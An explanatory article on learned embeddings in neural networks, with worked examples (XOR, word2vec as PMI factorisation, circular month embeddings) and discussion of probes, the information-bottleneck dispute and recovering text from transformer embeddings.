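# Embeddings as learned representations, and how the training objective shapes them

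## What is an embedding?

In machine learning, an embedding, also called a representation, is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input at one of its layers. The input can be a word, a sentence, a photograph, a film or a customer, and the list can have two entries or several thousand. Programs treat the list as the coordinates of a point in space, where similar inputs can lie near one another. A search engine can find documents by looking up the points nearest to a query, and a language model predicts the next word from the embedding at the last position in the text.

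The numbers in an embedding are learned rather than set by hand. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well on a measure its designers chose, and the embeddings are intermediate values the network computes to produce those outputs.

The idea of representing a word's meaning as a point in space is older than the neural networks that learn embeddings. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues rated words on how pleasant, intense and controlling they are, so "heartbreak" became the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). In *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this the first expression of the idea. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word, and the network learned a vector for each word in the process. Word2vec, a fast and freely available program released in 2013, made such vectors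 common.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds a constant to each result and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in the layer's output is the activation of one unit. After training, the weights stay fixed and the activations depend on the input. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* define the embedding of a data point as its vector of activations; the weights only specify the map that produces it.

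The standard toy problem is exclusive-or, or XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs solves it: Kang, in lecture slides on the problem, fits the best linear formula to the four cases and gets 0.5 for every one of them. Two hidden units between input and output are enough. With weights that follow a lecture at Wellesley College, the network is

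h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Embedding (h₁, h₂) | Output y | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The second column holds the embeddings. In general, the embedding of an input x at layer l is

h = f_l(x),

where f_l stands for everything the network does to the input up to and including layer l. Whatever comes after that layer is the readout. Here it is the single line y = h₁ − 2h₂. Course material from Calvin University splits a pretrained image classifier in the same way, into a "body" that computes embeddings and a "head" that turns them into predictions.

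The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are now at the same point. The four original inputs are the corners of a square with equal answers at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the 1s from the 0s. In the second column, a line such as h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5 separates them. *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, describes networks in general as a series of geometric moves that rearrange the data until the answer is easy to read out. The number of coordinates need not shrink in the process. It stays at two here and may grow in transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

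A person chose the weights above. Training has to find such weights, using a training objective, or loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the loss is the average squared error over the four cases, and the second readout weight is −1 instead of −2, the network outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), where the answer is 0, and the loss is 0.25. Increasing that weight slightly would raise the loss at a rate of 0.5 per unit of weight. This rate is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction, by the gradient times a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.5, the weight becomes −1.25, the output for (1, 1) drops to 0.75, and the loss drops to about 0.14. Further steps bring the weight closer and closer to −2. Real training updates all the weights together, including the first layer's, so the embeddings change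 too.

### Three things that go by the name

People who work with language models use "embedding" for at least three kinds of vector, and much confusion comes from not saying which one they mean.

The oldest use of "embedding" refers to a table. A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The table is a matrix E with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model fetches those four rows of E.

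This looks more like a dictionary than a layer of a network, but it is a layer. Write each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Suppose that the vocabulary has three words and that E has the (invented) rows

cat: (0.2, 0.9)
dog: (0.3, 0.8)
table: (−0.7, 0.1)

The one-hot vector for "dog" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by E gives 0 · (0.2, 0.9) + 1 · (0.3, 0.8) + 0 · (−0.7, 0.1) = (0.3, 0.8), which is the row for "dog". So the table is the weight matrix of a linear layer with no added constants and no ReLU. This is the only layer where the activations are the same numbers as some of the weights, because the input selects a single row and leaves it unchanged. Programs fetch the row directly just to avoid multiplying by tens of thousands of zeros.

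One-hot vectors carry no information about similarity. In an example from a lecture by Krishna (2026), the vectors for "motel" and "hotel" each have their single 1 in a different position, so they are no more similar than the vectors for any other two words. If the two words' rows in E are close together, that is a result of training.

A token has the same row of E wherever it occurs, so "bank" has one row whether the text is about money or rivers. A transformer then passes each token's vector through a stack of blocks (96 in the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model). Inside each block, a mechanism called attention adds in information from the vectors of other tokens. The result is a context-dependent embedding, so the vector for "bank" after "I walked along the pond" can differ from its vector in a text about loans.

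How much context an embedding reflects depends on the model's architecture. Jurafsky and Martin compare two sentences: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second. Most language models process text only from left to right, so they compute the same vectors for "it" in both sentences, because "tired" or "wide" comes later. BERT uses the words on both sides, so its vectors for "it" can differ between the two sentences.

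The readout, at the top of the stack, is a matrix that turns the last token's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, designers commonly reuse E for this matrix, with its rows and columns swapped, so the same table converts tokens to vectors at the input and vectors to logits at the output. The logit for "fish" is then the dot product of the last token's vector with E's row for "fish", computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

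A model with twelve blocks produces 48 context-dependent vectors for four tokens, one per token per block. "The embedding of this word" is therefore ambiguous unless the layer and surrounding text are specified, and different layers encode different information.

In the third use, which is commercial, companies sell models that return one vector for a whole passage. To produce it, the model typically averages its token vectors or keeps the one at a chosen position. A customer cuts documents into chunks and sends them to the model, which returns a vector for each chunk. *What are word embeddings?* (Foster, 2026) describes these vectors as containing a few thousand numbers each. The customer stores them, sends each new query through the same model and retrieves the chunks whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

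The definition h = f_l(x) covers all three kinds of embedding. For a vector in the embedding table, x is a single token and l is the first layer. For a context-dependent vector, x is a stretch of text, l is a later layer, and the embedding is the activations for one token. For search, x is a passage and the embedding is the model's final output.

### Distance, angle and direction

"Most similar" needs a definition, and the obvious one is distance: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The usual choice in language processing is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

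cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Cosine and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently. Jurafsky and Martin describe words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near them in Wikipedia, which gives (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996 and with "cherry" 0.018, which fits the words' meanings. But by Euclidean distance, "digital" is closer to "cherry" (about 2,400) than to "information" (about 2,830). This is because "information" has much larger counts than "digital", so its vector is much longer, though it points in nearly the same direction. Cosine ignores this difference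 in length. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the two measures rank neighbours identically.

A direction is a line through the embedding space, and moving along it generally changes many coordinates at once. The XOR network shows why directions matter more than single coordinates. Its readout is the dot product of the embedding with (1, −2). Adding (2, 1) to any embedding changes both coordinates but leaves the output the same, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The two inputs whose answer is 0 have embeddings (0, 0) and (2, 1), which differ by this step.

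Embeddings with thousands of coordinates cannot be viewed directly, so researchers often begin with principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of embeddings varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers commonly plot the first two components to picture an embedding space. For the four XOR embeddings, the first component points along roughly (0.87, 0.48) and accounts for 93% of the variance, but no cut-off along it separates the correct answers. The points fall in the order (0, 0), then the two at (1, 0), then (2, 1), and their answers are 0, 1, 1, 0. The second component, with the remaining 7% of the variance, separates the answers perfectly. The largest variation in a set of embeddings may therefore not be the variation that the output depends on, and a plot of the leading components may not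 show the latter.

A linear probe tests for one property at a time. A researcher gathers inputs for which the property's value is known, records their embeddings and trains a linear model to predict the property from them. The network's weights stay frozen, and the researcher tests the probe on inputs that weren't used to train it. In the XOR network, one can write the probes down without training. The probe for "at least one input is 1" is h₁ − h₂, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1 down the table, and the probe for "both inputs are 1" is h₂. No probe, linear or otherwise, can detect whether the first input is 1, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) share an embedding, even though the raw input includes that value directly.

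A probe can find a distinction in an embedding that the network's output does not depend on. For example, the probe h₂ tells (1, 1) apart from (0, 0), but the network outputs 0 for both.

### Learned and hand-designed features

A feature is a property of the input that the embedding encodes. Before learned embeddings became standard, people chose the features. For images, Zamir and Savarese give the example of colour histograms in *Representation Learning in Computer Vision*, which count the pixels in each of several chosen ranges of colour. The word counts above are similar. In both, someone fixed the meaning of each coordinate before looking at the data. For example, the 442 in the vector for "cherry" is the number of times "pie" appeared nearby.

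A word2vec embedding has between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, which Jurafsky and Martin write "don't have a clear interpretation". They also report that these vectors work better than raw counts on every language task, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. One likely reason is that counting treats "car" and "automobile" as two unrelated columns, so the counts don't reflect the similarity between a word that occurs near one and a word that occurs near the other. Training also determines what the units in a neural network's hidden layer compute. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, the layer is called "hidden" because nobody knows ahead of time what those units should compute.

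Training can arrive at different embeddings for the same task, even in a network with two hidden units. In the XOR example, one unit counts the 1s and the other detects a pair of them. These units are easy to describe because a person picked them. Another solution is h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. It also gives the correct output in all four cases, with zero loss, but it gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same embedding and separates (0, 1) from (1, 0), which the first network merged.

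## Why does training for prediction put useful information into a hidden layer?

In the XOR example, gradient descent changed a readout weight. The same kind of calculation gives the gradient at the embedding, which shows how the embedding would have to move to lower the loss. This gradient has a simple form in networks that predict one of several outcomes, such as the next word.

### The gradient at the embedding

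Let h be the embedding, and let the readout matrix W have one row wₖ for each possible outcome k. The logit for outcome k is zₖ = wₖ · h, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The target distribution q puts 1 on the outcome that occurred and 0 on the others. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that outcome. Because q sums to 1, it can take two forms:

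L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖzₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising zₖ slightly changes the first term of the second form at the rate −qₖ and the other term at the rate pₖ, so the gradient at each logit is pₖ − qₖ. Moving h changes zₖ in proportion to wₖ. Adding up over the outcomes gives

dL/dh = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)wₖ = Wᵀ(p − q).

Gradient descent moves h against the gradient, towards the readout vectors of outcomes to which the model gave too little probability and away from those to which it gave too much. The input affects this formula only through p and q. Gradient descent therefore moves h in the same way for two inputs with the same predictions and outcomes, however different the inputs look.

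Suppose "cat" and "dog" always come before "sleeps", and "Monday" always comes before "arrives". The readout vectors are (1, 0) for "sleeps" and (0, 1) for "arrives". "Cat", "dog" and "Monday" each have their own row in an embedding table. All three rows start at zero, and the step size is 1.

| Word | Prediction p | Target q | Gradient Wᵀ(p − q) | New embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
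| dog | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Monday | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

After one step, "cat" and "dog" are at the same point, and "Monday" lies in the opposite direction. The probability of the right next word has risen from 0.5 to 0.73 for all three. (The readout W would not have changed in this step anyway, because its gradient, (p − q)hᵀ, is zero while h is zero.) If "dog" had started on the wrong side, at (−1, 1), the model would have given "sleeps" a probability of only 0.12, and the push on "dog" would have been 0.88 per coordinate instead of 0.5. In real text, many different words can follow a given word, and the average push on its embedding depends on how often each one does. This is how word co-occurrence shapes an embedding table. The formula does not favour properties that people have names for or would use themselves.

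Gradient descent can change the rows of an embedding table directly because they are weights. In a deeper layer, the embedding is computed from the input, so gradient descent can change it only by changing the weights. Take a linear layer h = Vx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. A gradient step of size η on the input x changes V by −ηgxᵀ, which changes the embedding of any other input x′ by −η(x · x′)g. After a step on x = (1, 1, 0), the embedding of (0, 1, 1) moves half as far as that of x, because it shares one of x's two nonzero entries. One-hot inputs for different words share none, so the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" move independently. Inputs to deeper layers usually do overlap, so training on one changes the predictions for others, which can improve or worsen them.

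*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes how to carry the gradient down through any number of layers. The method multiplies the gradient at each unit's output by the slope of that unit's non-linearity, then multiplies the resulting vector by the transposed weights to get the gradient at the layer below. Computing Wᵀ(p − q) is the first step of this backward pass. The paper's networks used squared error, which changes the term at the output but not the backward pass through the hidden layers.

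### The family-tree network

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), an early demonstration of this procedure, used two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and family trees of the same shape. Earlier networks had generalised sensibly only because an experimenter had given similar concepts similar patterns of activity. Hinton wanted the network to find the patterns itself, so he gave each person a separate input unit, which made all pairs of people equally similar at the start.

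The network had to complete facts such as "Colin has-aunt ?". The 24 units for people fed into six hidden units, and twelve units for relationships fed into another six. Two more hidden layers, of twelve and six units, led to the output, where the network had to switch on the unit for the right person, or for both people if there were two answers. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, in 1,500 passes, and it completed the other four correctly.

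Judging by the weights into the six units for people, one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties was explicit in the input or the output. A unit for generation helps because it takes part in rules that cover many facts at once. In Hinton's example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the second person is old too. He noted that it is enough to list the people for whom a unit is active and ask whether dividing people that way helps to express the regularities of the task, without asking whether the network really understands "old".

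The gradient directly explains some of the similarity between embeddings. Colin and his sister Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts, so most facts about them push their embeddings in the same direction. But Colin and Alfonso, his counterpart in the Italian tree, have no relatives in common, and the network still gave English people and their Italian counterparts very similar embeddings. Because the trees have the same shape, later layers can apply the same weights to both families and use the nationality unit to select the right family. Embeddings can therefore become similar because the same computation works on both, even if the answers differ.

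The test used only four facts. The researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update (weight decay) to make the weights easier to interpret, so any weight that didn't help reduce the error shrank toward zero. The tidy units therefore came from prediction training combined with weight decay and a layer of only six units. Prediction training alone might have produced messier ones.

### What a layer must keep

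Once a network predicts well, there is another reason to expect useful information in its hidden layers, whatever route training took. If a layer computes the same embedding for two inputs, everything after it is also the same for both, including the output. Later layers cannot recover what an earlier one has discarded. So if the output depends on some distinction between inputs, every layer must preserve that distinction, provided that the layer is the only path from input to output. (In a transformer, the vector at one position is not the only path, since information can travel through other positions.)

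Information theory puts numbers on this. The mutual information between the input X and a layer's embedding T is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, in bits, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. The data processing inequality states that for successive layers T₁ and T₂, I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂). The same holds for information about the correct answer Y. An embedding is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the answer, so that I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). It is minimal as well if it keeps no more about the input than sufficiency requires.

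The XOR network's embedding is sufficient but not minimal, meaning that it keeps all the information needed for the answer and some that isn't. The four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits, and the answer carries 1. The embedding takes three values, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so it carries 1.5 bits about the input. The extra half-bit is useless because it only separates (0, 0) from (1, 1), which have the same answer. The alternative XOR solution also carries 1.5 bits, with a different useless half-bit. In both networks the loss and its gradient are zero, so further training would not remove the extra information.

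The argument guarantees that the hidden layer contains the information the network uses, but the layer may also contain useless information. Descriptions of learned representations often include the removal of useless information as well. MIT's course notes, for instance, define a representation as an encoding that keeps the essential information "while discarding irrelevant detail". In the example with "cat" and "dog", irrelevant detail would have survived if "dog" had started at (1, 1) instead of zero. Both logits would have been equal, so "dog" would have received the same push as "cat" and landed on (1.5, 0.5), still (1, 1) away from "cat". The readout gives both words the same probabilities there, so every later push would also be the same for both. The prediction loss would therefore never shrink the gap, though weight decay would.

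### The information-bottleneck dispute

Some researchers have argued that ordinary training removes irrelevant information anyway. The idea comes from the information bottleneck, which describes an ideal embedding as one that minimises

I(X; T) − βI(T; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth compared with the cost of keeping a bit about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that networks approach this ideal although their loss contains no term for compression.

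The researchers trained small networks on a yes-or-no task with twelve binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns. The hidden layers had at most twelve units each and used tanh, a non-linear function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's activations into 30 equal bins. In plots averaged over 50 networks, the layers gained information about the answer for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. They called this second phase compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks do well on new data.

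Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Once the error is low, these estimates mostly reflect the choice of batch, so the weights change largely at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this noise, under the constraint that the error stays low, leads to layers that contain as little information about the input as possible.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues traced the compression to the bins used to estimate mutual information. In a network without noise and with continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and embedding is generally infinite, because exact real numbers can carry unlimited detail. A finite estimate depends on how the researcher rounds the activations, which the network itself does not do. For example, a single unit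 that computes tanh(wx) for the inputs 0.5, 1 and 2 has activations of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96 when w = 1, which fall into three different bins. When w = 5, the activations are 0.987, 0.9999 and almost exactly 1, which all fall into the last bin. The estimate then counts the three inputs as one, although their activations still differ. Weights tend to grow during training, which pushes tanh units towards their limits and lowers the estimate.

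The compression phase disappeared when Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment with ReLU, which has no upper limit, instead of tanh. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits, using a different estimator. Computing the gradient from all examples at once removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression, but tanh networks trained this way compressed just as much. Compression also did not track performance on new data. A linear network generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted.

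One of their experiments partly supports the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered to the task and 70 that contributed only noise. As the network learned to use the 30, its information about the 70 rose and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole did not fall. The information about the 70 probably fell because noise from those inputs reached the output and raised the loss, so training reduced it. The gap between "cat" and "dog" above never affected the output, so it did not raise the loss.

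The replies have not shown that the claim holds in general. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, contrary to the result of Saxe and colleagues. But Geiger (2020) reviewed the literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and found evidence on both sides. He concluded that an apparent loss of information is often a geometric effect, in which embeddings crowd together and an estimator that rounds them can't tell them apart. Such estimates can violate the data processing inequality, which true mutual information always obeys.

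*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026), which Geiger also co-authored, reports tests on about 500 classifiers with noise built into the network, which makes the mutual information finite without binning. The team measured how tightly the embeddings of each class clustered at the end of training. Tighter clusters mostly went with more information about the input, the opposite of what we would expect if compression and clustering were the same thing. On the training data, the rank correlation between mutual information and a measure of how spread out the clusters are was −0.75 in one set of experiments and −0.46 in another. The correlation was positive with some training settings.

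Adilova and colleagues explain that an embedding can carry little information either because its clusters are tight or because noise drowns out the differences within wide clusters. They suspect that how well a network generalises affects both the amount of information and the tightness of the clusters, but they don't test this, and they warn that their figures depend on the estimators. They also point to reversible networks, which are designed so that the input can be computed from the embedding. These networks classify new images about as well as the best ordinary networks of their kind, so a network need not discard detail to generalise.

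### Recovering text from embeddings

Estimates of mutual information are hard to trust, but a more direct test is to try to reconstruct the input. Morris and colleagues did this in 2023 by training a second network to recover text from the output of a text encoder. Such reconstructions are typically approximate, and when one lacks a detail, either the encoder's output doesn't contain it or the second network failed to recover it.

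Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a stronger result for transformers that read from left to right. If training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one, no two different prompts have the same final embedding at their last token. The proof requires smooth non-linearities, which excludes ReLU. The distance between the embeddings of any two different prompts is then a smooth function of the weights, and the weights that make it zero form an infinitely thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights miss this set with probability one. Training preserves this result because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten a region of it onto such a set.

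They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both far above their threshold of one millionth for a collision. Distances at different layers are hard to compare, though, because the vectors may also differ in length.

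Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. The algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that vector, then uses the known token to find the second in the same way, and so on. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position. Finding one new token from each vector is much easier than recovering a whole text from a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that recovery from a single vector is possible in principle and left an efficient method to future work.

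*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a language model is not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, because attention, normalisation and other parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same result. It is invertible if the inputs are restricted, for example to text. The number of possible prompts is finite and their embeddings lie in a continuous space, so two prompts are very unlikely to have exactly the same embedding.

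In the models tested, then, hidden layers do not erase irrelevant detail, though they may leave it very faint. In the XOR network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) share an embedding only because a person set both weights on the inputs to exactly 1. If the weight on x₁ is 1.001 in both hidden units, the embedding of (1, 0) becomes (1.001, 0.001), while that of (0, 1) stays at (1, 0). The output for (1, 0) is 0.999, which is close enough to 1 for almost any purpose. The embedding now distinguishes all four input pairs, so it carries the full 2 bits. But to tell (1, 0) from (0, 1), a probe would have to detect a difference of 0.001 in each coordinate, which a little noise would hide.

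## Why do word embeddings have the geometry they have?

In the earlier example, "cat" and "dog" moved to the same point because the same word followed both. In real text a word has thousands of neighbours, and a single gradient step doesn't show where their combined effect will leave it. Researchers can calculate this for word2vec because its network consists only of two embedding tables, and training depends on the text only through how often each pair of words occurs close together.

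### From word pairs to dot products

Word2vec moves a window along the text and collects pairs of a centre word w and a context word c that occurs within a few positions of it. Every word has one vector for when it is the centre word and another, in a separate table, for when it is a context word. People normally keep the centre-word table and ignore the other.

A softmax over the whole vocabulary for every pair would be slow. The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, replaces it with a yes-or-no task. For each real pair, the program draws k context words at random, with common words more likely, and the model has to tell the real pair from the random ones (the negative samples). The model's probability that a pair is real is

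σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c)),

and training tries to maximise, for each real pair,

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · c′),

where the sum runs over the k negative samples c′. A gradient step on a real pair moves w towards c by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(w · c). A step on a negative sample moves w away from c′ in proportion to σ(w · c′). As with softmax, the push is the gap between the prediction and the truth.

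In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where these pushes balance. Let #(w, c) be the number of times a pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and |D| the number of pairs in all. Negative sampling produces the same pair k#(w)#(c)/|D| times on average. Writing x for w · c, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

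#(w, c) log σ(x) + k (#(w)#(c)/|D|) log σ(−x).

Its slope is #(w, c) σ(−x) − k (#(w)#(c)/|D|) σ(x), which has to be zero at the maximum. Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = exp(x), this gives

w · c = log [#(w, c)|D| / (#(w)#(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs, with "snow" as the centre word in 100 and "ski" as the context word in 200. By chance they would occur together twice. If they occur together 20 times, their PMI is log 10, or 2.30. With k = 5, the best dot product is 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69, which the model converts to a ⅔ probability that the pair is real. That probability is correct, since the pair appears in training 20 times from the text and about 10 times as a negative sample.

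The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, far more than the number of dimensions in a word2vec vector. The vectors can therefore only approximate the PMI table, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation training will find. The formula also gives a dot product of minus infinity for any two words that never occur together.

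### Which approximation training finds

One could simply look for the short vectors whose dot products come closest to the PMI table in squared error. They turn out to be poor embeddings, because the large negative entries for pairs that rarely meet dominate the error. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, had more success by simplifying the loss and then solving it exactly. They use a single table for both roles and replace the logarithms with their approximation near x = 0. For k = 1, the loss for words i and j is then proportional to

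P(i, j)(x²/4 − x) + P(i)P(j)(x²/4 + x),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the words occur together and P(i)P(j) is the probability that they would do so by chance. Setting the slope to zero gives the best value of x, which they call M*:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M* is close to PMI when two words co-occur about as often as expected by chance. For words that co-occur 1.2 times as often as chance, both are 0.18. "Snow" and "ski" co-occur ten times as often as chance, and their M* is 1.64 while their PMI is 2.30. For a pair that never co-occurs, M* is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

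If the loss also gives every pair of words the same weight, training amounts to fitting the table M* in squared error, a problem with a known solution. An eigenvector of M* is a list v with one number per word that multiplication by M* only rescales, so that M*v = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. One can write the whole table as a sum over eigenvectors, M*(i, j) = Σ λ v(i) v(j), and the best approximation in d dimensions keeps the d terms with the largest eigenvalues, provided these are positive. The embedding of word i is therefore

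(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i)).

The square roots are there because a dot product multiplies two such vectors, which restores each λ.

When the weights start small and random, the model learns these directions in order of their eigenvalues, largest first. A direction with eigenvalue λ that starts at size s takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) time to grow, so stopping early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

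Karkada and colleagues tested how much the simplifications matter by comparing how well several kinds of word embedding complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to ?" through adding and subtracting vectors. They built each kind from two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions per word.

| Embedding | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Trained on the simplified loss | 65.1% |
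| Top eigenvectors of M* | 66.3% |
| Best fit to PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Best fit to PMI | 8.4% |

The leading directions in word2vec and in the simplified model also match. The words nearest the first direction are people's names, such as "scott" and "david". Those nearest the second include "government" and "council", and those nearest the third are words of location, such as "adjacent" and "near". These topics are frequent in Wikipedia, and a different collection of texts would presumably give a different list. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker", "laid") have no evident theme.

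### Why the months form a circle

Researchers had noticed that language models place the months of the year in a circle, and some suggested that the circle helps the models do sums such as "five months after November". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circle in plain word embeddings, which do no arithmetic. They trace the circle to a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, wherever in the year they fall.

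Four seasons are enough to see how this works. Let the entry in M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for adjacent seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones (invented values):

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the table gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.9 for summer and 0 for autumn. So it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. Moving every season one place along the calendar turns this list into (0, 1, 0, −1), the contrast between spring and autumn, and leaves the table as it was. The two contrasts must therefore have the same eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with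 eigenvalue 0.3. After scaling each list to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue, the embeddings are

| | λ = 1.9 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The dot product of winter and spring is 0.475 − 0.075 = 0.4, as it should be. The 0.69 is the same for all four seasons, so subtracting their average, as principal component analysis does, removes it. The two middle columns then vary the most, and they place the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 0.67. The last column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, so in three dimensions the circle bends into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues see the same saddle in the embeddings of the months and call the plots "calendar Pringles".

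For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves around the year. The wave with one cycle per year has two versions, a cosine and a sine, with equal eigenvalues. Together they give month m the coordinates r cos(2πm/12) and r sin(2πm/12), which place the months around a circle like the hours on a clock face. The other dimensions are waves with more cycles per year.

The symmetry guarantees waves, but not that the slowest one has the most variance. If opposite seasons had the value 0.4 and adjacent ones 0.1, the alternating list would have eigenvalue 1.2 and the two contrasts only 0.6, so a plot of the leading component would show winter and summer together at one end. In Wikipedia, the values for months fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so the slowest waves have the most variance. Small departures from the symmetry only distort the circle. For example, raising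 the winter–summer entry from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers one of the two equal eigenvalues to 0.7 and flattens the circle slightly, to radii of 0.59 and 0.67.

Years don't loop back from 2020 to 1700, so the same mathematics gives an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles are about those years. The names of US states vary in two dimensions, and their leading components change slowly across the map.

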